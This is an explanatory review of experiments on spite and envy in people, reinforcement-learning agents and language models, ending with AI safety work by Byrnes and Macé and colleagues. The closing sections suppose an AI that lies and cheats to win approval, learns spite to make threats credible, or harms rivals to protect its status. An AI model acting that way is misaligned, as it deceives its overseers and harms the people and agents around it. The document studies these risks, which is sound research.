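The behindness-averse students would pay 78 cents on average to reduce another person's income by a dollar when they had less than that person. This corresponds to an α of about 3.5 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. They behaved selfishly when they were ahead, so they were not unconditionally spiteful. People like them would have burned money at Warwick even at the highest price, where the poorest player needed an α above 3 to do so. But if they make up only a tenth of students, they cannot account for most of the burners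 there.

Fehr and Charness describe three similar analyses of large Danish and Swiss population samples. These found altruistic, inequality-averse and mostly selfish groups, but no spiteful one. Some participants were spiteful, but they were rare and differed too much from one another to form their own group, so the method placed them with the selfish or inequality-averse participants.

### Why the estimates differ

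The choice of participants explains part of the variation. Envious or spiteful people are somewhat more common in the general population than among students, and inequality-averse people are much more common. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that this is why their student sample had no inequality-averse group. In *Social preferences and political attitudes*, Kerschbamer and Müller (2020) found that nearly two-thirds of people in a large German sample were inequality-averse.

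Estimates of how common each preference is also depend on the statistical model. According to Bruhin and colleagues, an earlier Dutch study found a great deal of inequality aversion partly because its model did not allow for altruistic or purely selfish people. The equality equivalence test can also give the same label to someone who would forgo 50 cents to keep another person from getting ahead and someone who would forgo 5 dollars, so we can infer little from a group's size about how strong its members' preferences are.

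People also appear more hostile when they play against each other. In the pooled estimates that Fehr and Charness cite from Nunnari and Pozzi, the average α was 0.27 in dictator games and 0.73 in games where both players' choices affect the payoffs. The average β fell from 0.39 to 0.21. A person with the dictator-game averages would pay up to about 21 cents to destroy a dollar of a richer person's money, and a person with the other averages would pay up to about 42 cents. Neither would pay to harm an equal. Some of this difference probably reflects retaliation and fear.

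### Scarcity in Namibia and a refugee camp

A society's circumstances may affect how willing people are to harm one another. Jeon and Mago describe a 2014 study in which Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann ran a joy-of-destruction game with livestock farmers in southern Namibia. The farmers came from areas with similar cultures and political histories, but some areas had much better grazing land.

| Share who destroyed money | Low-yield areas | High-yield areas |
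|---|---|---|
| All participants | 40% | 23.3% |
| Those who expected their partner to destroy | 93% | 69% |
| Those who did not | 22% | 7% |

The figures imply that about a quarter of participants expected destruction in both the poorer and the richer areas, which suggests that scarcity did not increase destruction by making people more afraid of one another. The areas differed in how people acted on their expectations. In the poorer areas, about 16 percent of all participants destroyed money without expecting their partner to do so, compared with about 5 percent in the richer ones.

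Spite may explain some of these unprovoked cases, since fear and retaliation do not easily explain them. Prediger and colleagues attributed the difference to long exposure to scarcity and competition. But they could not assign people to live on good or bad land, and the areas may have differed in ways they did not measure. The destroyers were not all generally hostile, since 16 percent of them gave more than the median amount to a public good.

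Jeon and Mago report similar evidence from a study of Syrian refugees in the Zaatari camp in Jordan. Refugees in districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy others' money, particularly if the victim came from another district. Physical discomfort may also increase spite. In a 2025 experiment by Ingvild Almås and colleagues, people exposed to extreme heat made more destructive choices.

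### After a competition

Competition can make people more destructive even after it ends. In a 2016 experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge had participants compete and then play a joy-of-destruction game. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did, but winners and losers destroyed about the same amount of winners' money.

Envy would lead losers to attack winners, but it cannot explain why winners were especially harsh to losers. Winners may have wanted to extend their lead, thought that losers deserved less, or expected resentful losers to attack them. In a follow-up, Jauernig and Uhl attributed destruction after competition to both spite and pre-emptive retaliation.

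### Destroying money as part of a group

Many people become more destructive when they can share responsibility. Bauer and colleagues tested this with 795 Slovak students, who had 10 euros each and could pay 50 cents to destroy 5 euros of another person's money. Some decided alone. Others were in anonymous groups of three, where the computer picked one member's decision at random and applied it to the whole group without telling the other members whose it was.

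The experimenters focused on what students would do to a partner who did not destroy their money. When students decided alone, 4 percent chose to destroy the partner's money, compared with 13 percent in the anonymous groups. The same pattern appeared in two large samples of Slovak adults.

| Participants | Deciding alone | In an anonymous group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4% | 13% |
| Adults, partner could also destroy | 13% | 21% |
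| Adults, passive partner, option to help | 3.3% | 5.2% |

In a group, a participant's choice has only a one-in-three chance of taking effect. This lowers her expected cost and the victim's expected loss by the same proportion, so disliking the victim's payoff gives her no extra reason to destroy it. Bauer and colleagues attribute the increase in destruction to diffused responsibility, meaning that people feel less guilty when nobody can trace the harm to them. Negative reciprocity cannot explain the increase, because the victim had done no harm.

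Other versions of the student experiment support this explanation. When the group members sat together and could see one another's choices, 7 percent destroyed money, although each decision still had only a one-in-three chance of counting. When groups had to talk and agree on a decision, the rate fell to 2 percent. Of the few groups in which most members initially wanted to destroy money, 89 percent decided not to.

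Bauer and colleagues also checked whether being in a group simply makes people more eager to do something. At the end of one survey, they let participants change the colour of an emoticon, which affected nobody. People in the group condition were no more likely to do so than people who had decided alone.

These results suggest that some people have hostile wishes that they usually don't act on. The share who act on such wishes when they alone are responsible may therefore understate how many people have them. But when the partner was passive, the effect was only about 2 percentage points and just barely statistically significant.

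### Ethnic and political opponents

In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo found some evidence that people destroy more of an outsider's money than of a fellow group member's. The groups apparently have to mean something to the participants for this to happen. When Simunovic and colleagues sorted people into arbitrary groups, it made no significant difference whether the opponent belonged to the same group.

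Hostility towards an ethnic minority can spread by imitation. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, some with Roma partners. Participants who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them when the victim was Roma as when the victim belonged to their own ethnic group. This discrimination almost disappeared when peers behaved peacefully, whereas a preference for harming Roma regardless of what peers did would have appeared in both cases.

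Past violence may also make people more spiteful. In Aceh, an Indonesian province where a civil conflict lasted from 1976 to 2005, people who had experienced the conflict were more likely to destroy another player's money, especially if that player came from a different ethnic group. Some of them may have been taking revenge on the player for what other members of that group had done.

In the United States, political identity has an effect too, but studies disagree about which side is more hostile. In the online experiment by Jeon, Mago and S. M. Chowdhury, both Democrats and Republicans destroyed more when they knew the partner's party, and the increase was larger among Democrats. Republicans destroyed more when the partner was richer, and responded to the partner's party only when they did not know the partner's income. In a 2022 study, Mill and Morgan found that Donald Trump's voters were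 more spiteful in general but did not single out opponents. Hillary Clinton's voters were especially willing to harm Trump supporters.

Friendly contact may reduce spite. Jeon and Mago report an experiment in which 22 percent of participants who had not hugged before the game destroyed money, while none of those who had hugged did. Hugging may create goodwill, but it also makes an encounter less anonymous, so participants may have held back out of embarrassment.

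### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people pay to punish others for being generous, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared it across 16 cities in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Their participants, mostly students, played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common fund, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could spend 1 token to reduce any other member's earnings by 3.

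Suppose Ann contributes nothing, Ben contributes all 20 of his tokens, and the other two players contribute 10 each. The fund pays everyone 16 tokens, so Ann has 36 and Ben has 16. If Ann then pays to take tokens from Ben, she is harming someone who has just made her richer. Neither envy nor inequality aversion can explain this, because Ben is already poorer than she is.

In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, participants rarely punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they punished such contributors about as heavily as they punished free riders, who contribute little but benefit from what others contribute. This behaviour, called antisocial punishment, was more common in societies with weaker rule of law and norms of civic cooperation. With only 16 cities, it is hard to tell which features of a society matter.

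Revenge is a plausible motive for much of this punishment. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a free rider who lost tokens in one round could guess that the biggest contributors were responsible. Bauer and colleagues note that some participants also pre-emptively punished people who they expected would punish them. Jeon and Mago mention that others may have wanted to establish their status. Antisocial punishment is therefore evidence that hostility to cooperators varies greatly between places, but it does not measure how much of that hostility is spite.

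### Personality and destruction

If spite is a stable trait, personality questionnaires should help predict who destroys money, but so far they have done so inconsistently. Jeon and Mago report that Kessler and colleagues found less destruction among people who scored high on neuroticism and extraversion, and more among those who were open to new experiences. The more open people may have destroyed money just to see what would happen, especially since it cost them nothing.

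The results for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more intuitive. Raihani and Deutchman linked these traits to more destruction, especially in competitive settings. Their Indian participants scored higher on the traits than the Americans and were also more likely to behave antisocially. In the Montpellier experiment, Machiavellian people also destroyed more. But Dark Triad questionnaires also measure distrust, and someone who distrusts her partner may destroy money out of fear rather than spite.

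David Marcus and colleagues published a spitefulness questionnaire in 2014 that would provide a more direct test, but none of the personality studies in Jeon and Mago's review used it. The review also discusses traits with little obvious connection to spite. People with stronger entrepreneurial characteristics destroyed more in two studies, while willingness to take risks made no difference in Abbink and de Haan's game.

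Mood is not a reliable predictor either. One experiment found that a good mood increased destruction, particularly among people confident in their entrepreneurial abilities. But a study of Chinese students during the COVID-19 pandemic linked a rise in antisocial behaviour to depression and low mood.

How people behave in one game may predict their behaviour in another better than a questionnaire does. Bruhin and colleagues found that their three groups were stable over time, and that adding a student's group to personality and demographic data substantially improved predictions of how she would reward, punish or return trust. The behindness-averse students punished unfair behaviour more than the others and did not reward kindness. However, they did return money to people who had trusted them when this was not too expensive, although the model predicted they never would.

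## Artificial agents that have been given envy or tested for spite

Experimenters have to infer people's motives from their choices, but the designer of an artificial agent can build in a motive and watch what the agent does. This is easiest in reinforcement learning, where the designer assigns numerical rewards to events and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In an early experiment, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained agents that disliked being behind or ahead of one another (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*).

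### A reward that includes envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, put groups of five agents in a simple video game where each apple an agent ate was worth 1 point. A selfish agent's reward was the points it earned. For the other agents, the researchers subtracted the two gap terms of the Fehr–Schmidt formula:

u_i = r_i − (α/4)·Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β/4)·Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

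Here r_i is what agent i earns at that moment, and the sums run over the four other agents. The letter e stands for a running total of recent earnings. The formula needs this total because two agents rarely eat an apple at the same instant, so comparing their earnings moment by moment would produce meaningless gaps. At each step the total is

e_i(now) = k·e_i(previous step) + r_i(now)

where k is a constant below 1, so that older apples gradually stop counting. Hughes and colleagues describe the α term as a simplified model of envy and the β term as a simplified model of guilt.

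They got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, compared with human averages of 0.467 and 0.331. But these numbers are not comparable, because a gap counts against an agent at every step and against a person in a one-shot game only once. If k were 0.95, for example, a single apple would add 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the running totals, so a β of 0.05 would weigh about as much as a β of 1 in a one-shot game.

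### Cleaning a river and sharing an orchard

The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents keep a river free of waste. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each agent does better by eating apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back.

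In both games, an agent could also pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, the same rate as the lowest price for burning money at Warwick.

| Type of agent | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Failed to cooperate | Failed to cooperate |
| Guilty (dislikes being ahead) | Two of the five cleaned regularly, and the group earned much more | Small improvement |
| Envious (dislikes being behind) | No improvement | Fined agents that ate too much, and the apples lasted longer |

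Guilt worked in Cleanup because an agent that was ahead could narrow the gap by cleaning, which produced more apples for the others. Envy did not help there, since fining an agent does little to make cleaning attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, but the fines used up much of the group's gain. Guilty agents avoided this waste, but they were easy to exploit and needed most of the group to be guilty too.

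Envy and guilt both helped partly by giving agents an early signal of distant consequences. An agent that overeats in Harvest does not lose out until much later, but an envious neighbour responds to the gap between their rewards and fines the overeater straight away. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared.

Envious agents fined those that ate too much because overeating was how agents got ahead. These fines resemble punishment for breaking a norm, but the reward has no term for norms or blame, so it would also give envious agents a reason to fine an agent that had got ahead harmlessly.

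A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix confirms this. Two agents were in separate rooms, and the left room had twice as many apples as the right. The agent on the right could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten, but it gained no apples by doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it.

This is money burning against a richer, passive partner. More than nine in ten of the Czech and Slovak students spared the richer partner's money in a similar task, so people evidently have restraints that the agents' reward did not include. The agents were not spiteful, because the formula gives them no reason to harm an equal. Their behaviour also cannot show that envy arises by itself, since the researchers built it in. Hughes and colleagues left open whether a dislike of inequality would evolve in such agents without being designed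 in.

### Later work on guilt and responsibility

Some later researchers tried to make agents respond to how others got their rewards. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises Hughes and colleagues for comparing rewards while ignoring each agent's part in producing the situation. Its agents estimate how their surroundings would look if another agent had been absent a moment earlier. They use the difference to scale that agent's reward before comparing it with their own. As a group, these agents earned more than agents with the original envy and guilt terms, and they cooperated slightly more.

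Other agents have been given guilt without envy. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), two agents take turns choosing between a safe option and a lottery that affects them both. The chooser incurs a penalty when its partner falls short, and the size of that penalty comes from human experimental data rather than being picked by hand.

None of these designs rewards an agent purely for its lead over others. An agent rewarded that way would behave differently from the envious ones in Harvest. If its reward were its own points minus the average of the other four agents' points, it would lose 1 point by issuing a fine but lower that average by 12.5, so it would gain by fining any agent within reach, including those already far behind. It is unclear whether anyone has trained agents this way in a game like Harvest. Programs that learn chess or Go by trying to win do have a purely relative goal,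 but one player's win is always the other's loss, so they never have to choose between gaining more and leading by more.

### Language models as ultimatum responders

If language models have motives, they acquire them less directly. The models first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Researchers cannot determine a value of α from this training, so they test the models with the same games they use on people.

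The most informative recent ultimatum experiment is in Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). He tested 12 small models that anyone can download and run, some of them from before 2025. Each model responded to nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games per offer. Rejecting an offer left the responder with nothing in the ordinary version of the game and with 40 points in the other version.

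A responder who cares only about her own points should accept any offer in the first version and reject offers below 40 in the second. A spiteful responder should demand more. Assuming that a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, a responder with an a of −0.3 in Levine's formula accepts only offers above 23 points in the first version and above 54 in the second, where she would turn down an equal split.

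Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason before answering, clearly followed the incentive. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, its rejection rate was above 95 percent for offers of up to 37 points, and it accepted offers of 40 or more. A selfish responder would behave the same way, so little of this behavior can be attributed to spite.

The other models' choices are harder to connect with any motive. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Qwen2.5-14B became more likely to accept low offers when rejection paid more. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, but in the new version it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those would also have earned it more. Bin Tareaf points out that people often reject offers below about a third of the total, and concludes that Qwen3-32B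 was reproducing a boundary it had memorised.

Two older models, Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2, rejected almost every offer in the ordinary game, including equal splits, which people almost never reject. The models were more likely not responding to the payoffs at all than showing extraordinary spite. An experimenter who saw only their average rejection rate could easily mistake this for hostility.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the ultimatum game answers of Google's Gemma and estimated an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54. This α is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's average, although the paper describes it as substantially lower than in people. The β is higher than their average. A player with these values would pay up to about 31 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to one richer person, but would never pay to harm an equal.

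### A test designed to detect envy

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested for envy explicitly. Their eight models included GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose among four ways of giving points to itself and another model. It could then revise its choice twice, first after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. There were 896 of these conversations for each of three sets of payoffs. One set was as follows:

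| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other model | Best option under Levine's formula if a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Above −0.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | Between −1 and −0.2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | Never the only best option |
| D | −3 | −5 | Below −1 |

A model that chooses B over A gets 1 point less and the other model gets 5 less, the same 1-to-5 ratio as in Ann's game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn, and Mistral Small reliably chose it too. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call the first two ethical but rigid and Mistral Small consistently cooperative. These labels do not fit the payoffs, since the other model does much better under A.

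Choosing B is not good evidence of spite either. Option A leaves the model behind, so someone who strongly dislikes being behind would also choose B. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, that person's α (dislike of being behind) must exceed their β (dislike of being ahead) by more than 0.5, which is not true of the average person. Every option leaves a gap of two points, so a player who wanted equality could not show it.

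A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the game as an evaluation alongside another model and reported who was leading, so the models could reasonably have treated winning as the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defended its two-point lead as "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) studied models debating one another and found that they hardly seemed competitive until the prompt explicitly told them to compete.

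Some models did give up more. After an aggressive move by its opponent, Qwen3-30B switched from A to C, losing four points to take eight from the other model. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but retaliation explains it at least as well. A stable preference for harm does not explain it, because a player spiteful enough to prefer C to B would like D at least as much as C. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also report that Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive overall, but they show heat maps of composite scores, not the share of choices that destroyed points, and no people played the game for comparison.

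A group of eight models, with Claude Haiku replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered envy questionnaires, including an adapted Benign and Malicious Envy Scale. Their average agreement with the malicious statements ranged from about 3.2 to 4.6, on a scale that the paper gives as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 6 in another. Asked to suppose that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." But its answers were the most modest of the eight on another questionnaire, which asked models to compare themselves with an imaginary sibling. Most models denied being envious when asked directly, and they expressed less hostility when the questions were about a workplace. The answers seem to depend more on the kind of text each question prompts than on a settled attitude to rivals.

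### The missing money-burning test

There appears to be no sound money-burning or joy-of-destruction test of language models themselves. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people burned the earnings of workers who had used a model. Researchers have let models pay to reduce others' payoffs, but usually after someone has behaved badly.

In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model sees a dictator divide 30 points with a third party and can give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The number of points they had to give up affected the models' choices less than it affected people's. Since the dictator has not harmed the model, this is closest to the third-party punishment that Fehr and Fischbacher found in people. A model that punishes unfair dictators may not be spiteful toward anyone else.

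*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test for spite. Two players start with 100 points each. Each can give 50 to the other, and the gift doubles in value. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not. It can then remove 30 of the partner's points, giving up 1 of its own for every 5 removed. This design tests negative reciprocity, but it would test for spite if the first stage were removed and the partner could not act.

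The nearest thing to unprovoked harm comes from public goods games in which players can punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models punished the members who had contributed most to the common fund, as human participants in Muscat and Athens did. People may do this in revenge for earlier punishment, but the models did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Envy cannot explain it either, since high contributors end up poorer than low contributors.

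However, the pattern weakened as models got larger, from a slope of 0.62 in a very small model to 0.41 in one about nine times its size, and it reversed elsewhere in the study. It also shifted considerably when the researchers changed the wording. A settled wish to harm generous players should not depend on such details. A small model may simply tend to write a larger number next to a larger contribution, which would look like hostility in the data.

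### From a model's choice to its motive

Many of these experiments are described in language models' training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models and found that most of them then rejected more ultimatum offers, as people do. The paper suggests that this may be because the game and its emotional effects are so well documented in the training data. Asking models whether they recognise the game does not solve this problem, because in Bin Tareaf's tests their answers did not predict how they played. It is more informative to change the payoffs, as he did, so that the well-known response no longer pays.

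A model may also be predicting what a person would do instead of choosing for itself. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ. A model that rejects 4 euros out of 20 could be predicting a person's response, unless the experimenter has made clear whose decision it is.

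Instructions can give language models almost any preference. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) assigned characters to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. On a scale from −1 (strongly prefers unequal payoffs) to 1 (strongly prefers equal ones), models told to take the two extreme positions averaged −0.99 and 0.98 in games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that even an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, significantly affected how models shared money in the dictator game, although they often strongly preferred fair splits.

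Training a model to be agreeable could prevent hostility or just hide it. Abels and colleagues tested three models on 15 simple choice tasks, including Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test, and on three games against scripted partners. With no assigned character, all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the simple tasks. In the games, where several goals conflicted, they gave almost all the weight to their own. A generous result on the simple tasks, which are the kind economists use to identify spiteful people, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act elsewhere.

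Abels and colleagues also found that the models gave very little weight to payoff gaps, but the study's formula could miss spite. It does not allow a negative weight on the partner's payoff, and it uses the same weight for a gap whether the player is ahead or behind. A spiteful player wants a smaller gap when she is behind and a larger one when she is ahead, so a single weight could average out these opposite preferences and make her look indifferent.

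Results from one model are weak evidence about others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* found that models' choices in the ultimatum game varied with the size of the stakes and with whether they faced a human or another AI, so a model that doesn't reduce a person's payoff might still reduce another model's.

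Finally, the points in these games are usually worth nothing to the model, so giving up 1 point to destroy 5 is not a real loss for it, as burning money is for a person. Choices can be given real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 leading models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. Their preferences were largely similar, and the more capable models had stronger and more consistent ones. An experimenter could use the same method to test for spite by letting a model take on a task it usually avoids in order to make another model's outcome worse.

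## Would a machine built with human status instincts be spiteful?

Language models pick up habits from human text, but designers could build human social drives directly into another kind of machine. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and think on similar principles to the human brain (*A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, 2026). Nobody has built one, so any forecast of how hostile it would be has to combine theories like his with evidence on people.

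### Writing drives into a reward function

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetically specified rules and supplies the innate drives, which make food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. These drives do the same job as the reward function in reinforcement learning. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and could put whatever they liked in it.

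Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, explains why AI developers might copy human drives. He imagines that someone has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. He does not know how to write a reward for a goal as complicated as "what people would want if they knew more". But some people grow up honest and kind, so human drives can evidently produce those traits. He still thinks his scenario would probably end in human extinction.

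He does not want to copy every drive. His examples of what to leave out include bloodlust and status-seeking.

### One circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes traces both compassion and spite to a single brain circuit. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and similar cues first register that Ann is thinking about another person. Her attention to her own bodily feelings then lapses for a fraction of a second, so any feeling her brain represents at that moment is one she attributes to the other person. If he seems pleased or displeased, the circuit gives her a reward or a penalty. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

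R = A·F·P

P is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if he seems unhappy. F is positive if Ann sees him as a friend and negative if she sees him as an enemy. A is her physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake.

Suppose Ben loses money and looks miserable, so P is −1, and A is 2. If F is 0.5, Ann gets a penalty of 1 and wants to help him. If F is −0.5, she gets a reward of 1. A learning agent seeks out whatever has rewarded it before, so she will come to want Ben's losses and not just enjoy them. In this theory, the sign of F determines whether Ann feels compassion or spite, and people feel spite only towards enemies.

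The same circuit produces two further motives, because it is especially active when the other person is thinking about Ann, for example when he turns and makes eye contact. Byrnes gives all four a name:

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer |
| Feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights |

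Byrnes argues that people seek prestige because of Approval Reward, and dominance because of a separate "drive to feel feared", which is satisfied when others submit. He doubts that evolution could have built in a desire for status itself, because the concept is too abstract for genes to specify.

In his current view, envy is not a social instinct either. If Sally has a juice box and Ann has none, Ann feels the same frustration as when her own juice is missing from her lunch bag. But because Sally seems to be causing the frustration, Ann may start to see her as an enemy and look for an excuse to quarrel. On this account, malicious envy is ordinary craving followed by a change in F.

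The theory fits the experiments fairly well, although Byrnes did not design it to explain them. Ann has no reason to treat a passive stranger with the same earnings as an enemy, and few people destroy such a partner's money. She does have a reason if her partner has just burned her money, and nearly half of the Czech and Slovak students would retaliate in that case. The students' restraint towards a richer, passive partner is harder to explain with the theory, unless frustration rarely leads people to treat a stranger as an enemy.

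But Byrnes's theory is hard to refute because it is flexible enough to fit many results. He leaves open most of what determines F. When a reader objected that people envy friends and feel compassion for wounded enemies, he replied that F can flip within a second or two as attention shifts. He calls his specific circuits "much more new and speculative" than the rest of his picture. In June 2026 he also added a note to an older essay on status, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it.

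### Leaving out spite but keeping approval

Byrnes says the "easy and obvious" way to remove spite is to make F always positive, so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward never occur. He thinks the machine could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

However, Ann recognises other people's feelings using the parts of her brain that represent her own. A machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, or misread people in less predictable ways. Byrnes therefore says designers might need to include a little spite, or include it only during training, unless they find a workaround. He has also suggested that a sense of fairness might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, so removing one could remove the other.

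Status-seeking is harder to remove, because Byrnes wants to keep Approval Reward, the drive he thinks produces it. A machine with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping people to tables and drugging them. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this tendency by making them take pride in being honest and respecting what others want. But a machine that craved a particular person's approval could learn that seeming honest works as well as being honest, and Byrnes expects it to lie and cheat to be admired. He tentatively suggests making the machine enjoy understanding things, hoping it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

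### How training could select for spite

Removing a drive from the reward function may not prevent spite, because training could create it in another way. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers how this could happen in AI systems generally. It defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes hatred of particular groups and revenge taken for its own sake, so it is broader than the unconditional spite that the joy-of-destruction game was designed to detect. Macé and colleagues agree that a general wish to do others great harm is rare in people, while the desire to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous.

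They describe four ways in which training could produce such preferences.

**Spite can make threats believable.** In the ultimatum game, a responder whose a is −0.5 in Levine's formula turns down anything below 6.67 euros out of 20. A proposer who knows this has to offer her at least that much, but can offer a selfish responder almost nothing. A training process that keeps the highest earners will then favour the spiteful responder, who never has to reject an offer. Her spite is more than a tactic, because she really does want to harm a stingy proposer, and training favours her because wanting this raises her earnings. The advantage depends on proposers being able to tell what she wants. If they cannot, she gets the same offers as everyone else and loses money whenever she rejects one.

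If developers keep only the agent that finishes first, an agent can win by damaging its rivals. This incentive should be stronger with one rival than with many, at least when each act harms only one rival. Suppose an agent's score is its lead over its rivals' average, and it can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of a rival's. Against a single rival, this increases its lead by 4. Against ten, it lowers their average by only 0.5, so the agent's lead shrinks by 0.5.

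An agent can learn spite by copying people. Macé and colleagues give the example of a system trained on demonstrations by someone who often retaliates without gaining anything. The experiments suggest that such a system would learn revenge more readily than general spite, because far more people retaliate than harm someone who has spared them.

**Training can fail to remove excessive punishment.** Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct its severity. The agents could later inflict it on someone for a minor offence. Macé and colleagues suggest that human vengeance may have extended beyond its original purpose in a similar way, since people take revenge even on those they will never meet again.

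The second mechanism and the punishment example both require agents to interact with each other during training. One reader pointed out in a reply that language model training had not yet included such interaction.

### Less spite and worse deals

Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could judge agents by their absolute performance, give them some reward for helping others, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it. Developers could also replace training games in which one player's gain is another's loss, and filter vengeful examples out of human training data.

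To do this well, developers would need to distinguish spite from useful punishment. An agent that never punishes encourages others to exploit it, so developers would have to learn whether a given agent punishes to prevent future harm or because it wants the offender to suffer. Money-burning experiments show that motives are hard to infer from behaviour, although developers may also be able to examine an AI's reasoning.

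Making an agent less spiteful could also leave it with worse deals. In the ultimatum example, a responder who loses her spite can no longer count on 6.67 euros. An AI that shares human values could also get less from a hostile competitor who knows that it is reluctant to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. Competitors may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have committed to a strategy in advance. Reducing spite would also matter most when developers have failed to give the AI good values, and in that case humanity would not lose from its bad bargains. On balance, they think reducing spite is "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

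Macé and colleagues argue for trying to remove spite early on the grounds that agents tend to protect their preferences, so the change could last even if developers get the AI's other goals wrong. But developers would have to predict which early motives will survive into the finished system, and the researchers are not confident that anyone can.

### The case for expecting hostility

Macé and colleagues mention "high concern for honor or status" as a separate motive that might lead AIs into destructive conflict, because people accept great harm to themselves and inflict it on others to protect their standing. They do not develop the point. The fuller argument below is an inference from their work, Byrnes's theory and the experiments.

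It begins with the claim that a machine that wants rank will treat another's gain as its own loss. Whether this is true depends on which status instinct the machine has:

| What the machine wants | When another's gain is a loss to it |
|---|---|
| To be admired | When admirers turn their attention to the other |
| To be feared | When the gain makes the other harder to intimidate |
| To rank above others | When the gain costs it a place |
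| To see its enemies suffer | Whenever the one who gains is an enemy |

Only the last of these motives is spite. With the others, the machine would have a reason to harm a rival only while doing so improved its own position. A machine that wanted only to be first would gain nothing by hurting someone far below it, but it would still have a reason to hurt someone close to overtaking it.

A powerful machine could also destroy things cheaply. In Levine's formula, Ann pays 1 dollar to destroy 5 only if a is below −0.2. If a machine could destroy 1,000 dollars' worth for 1 dollar, an a just below −0.001 would be enough. Someone with such a mild preference would look selfish in almost any experiment where destruction had a price.

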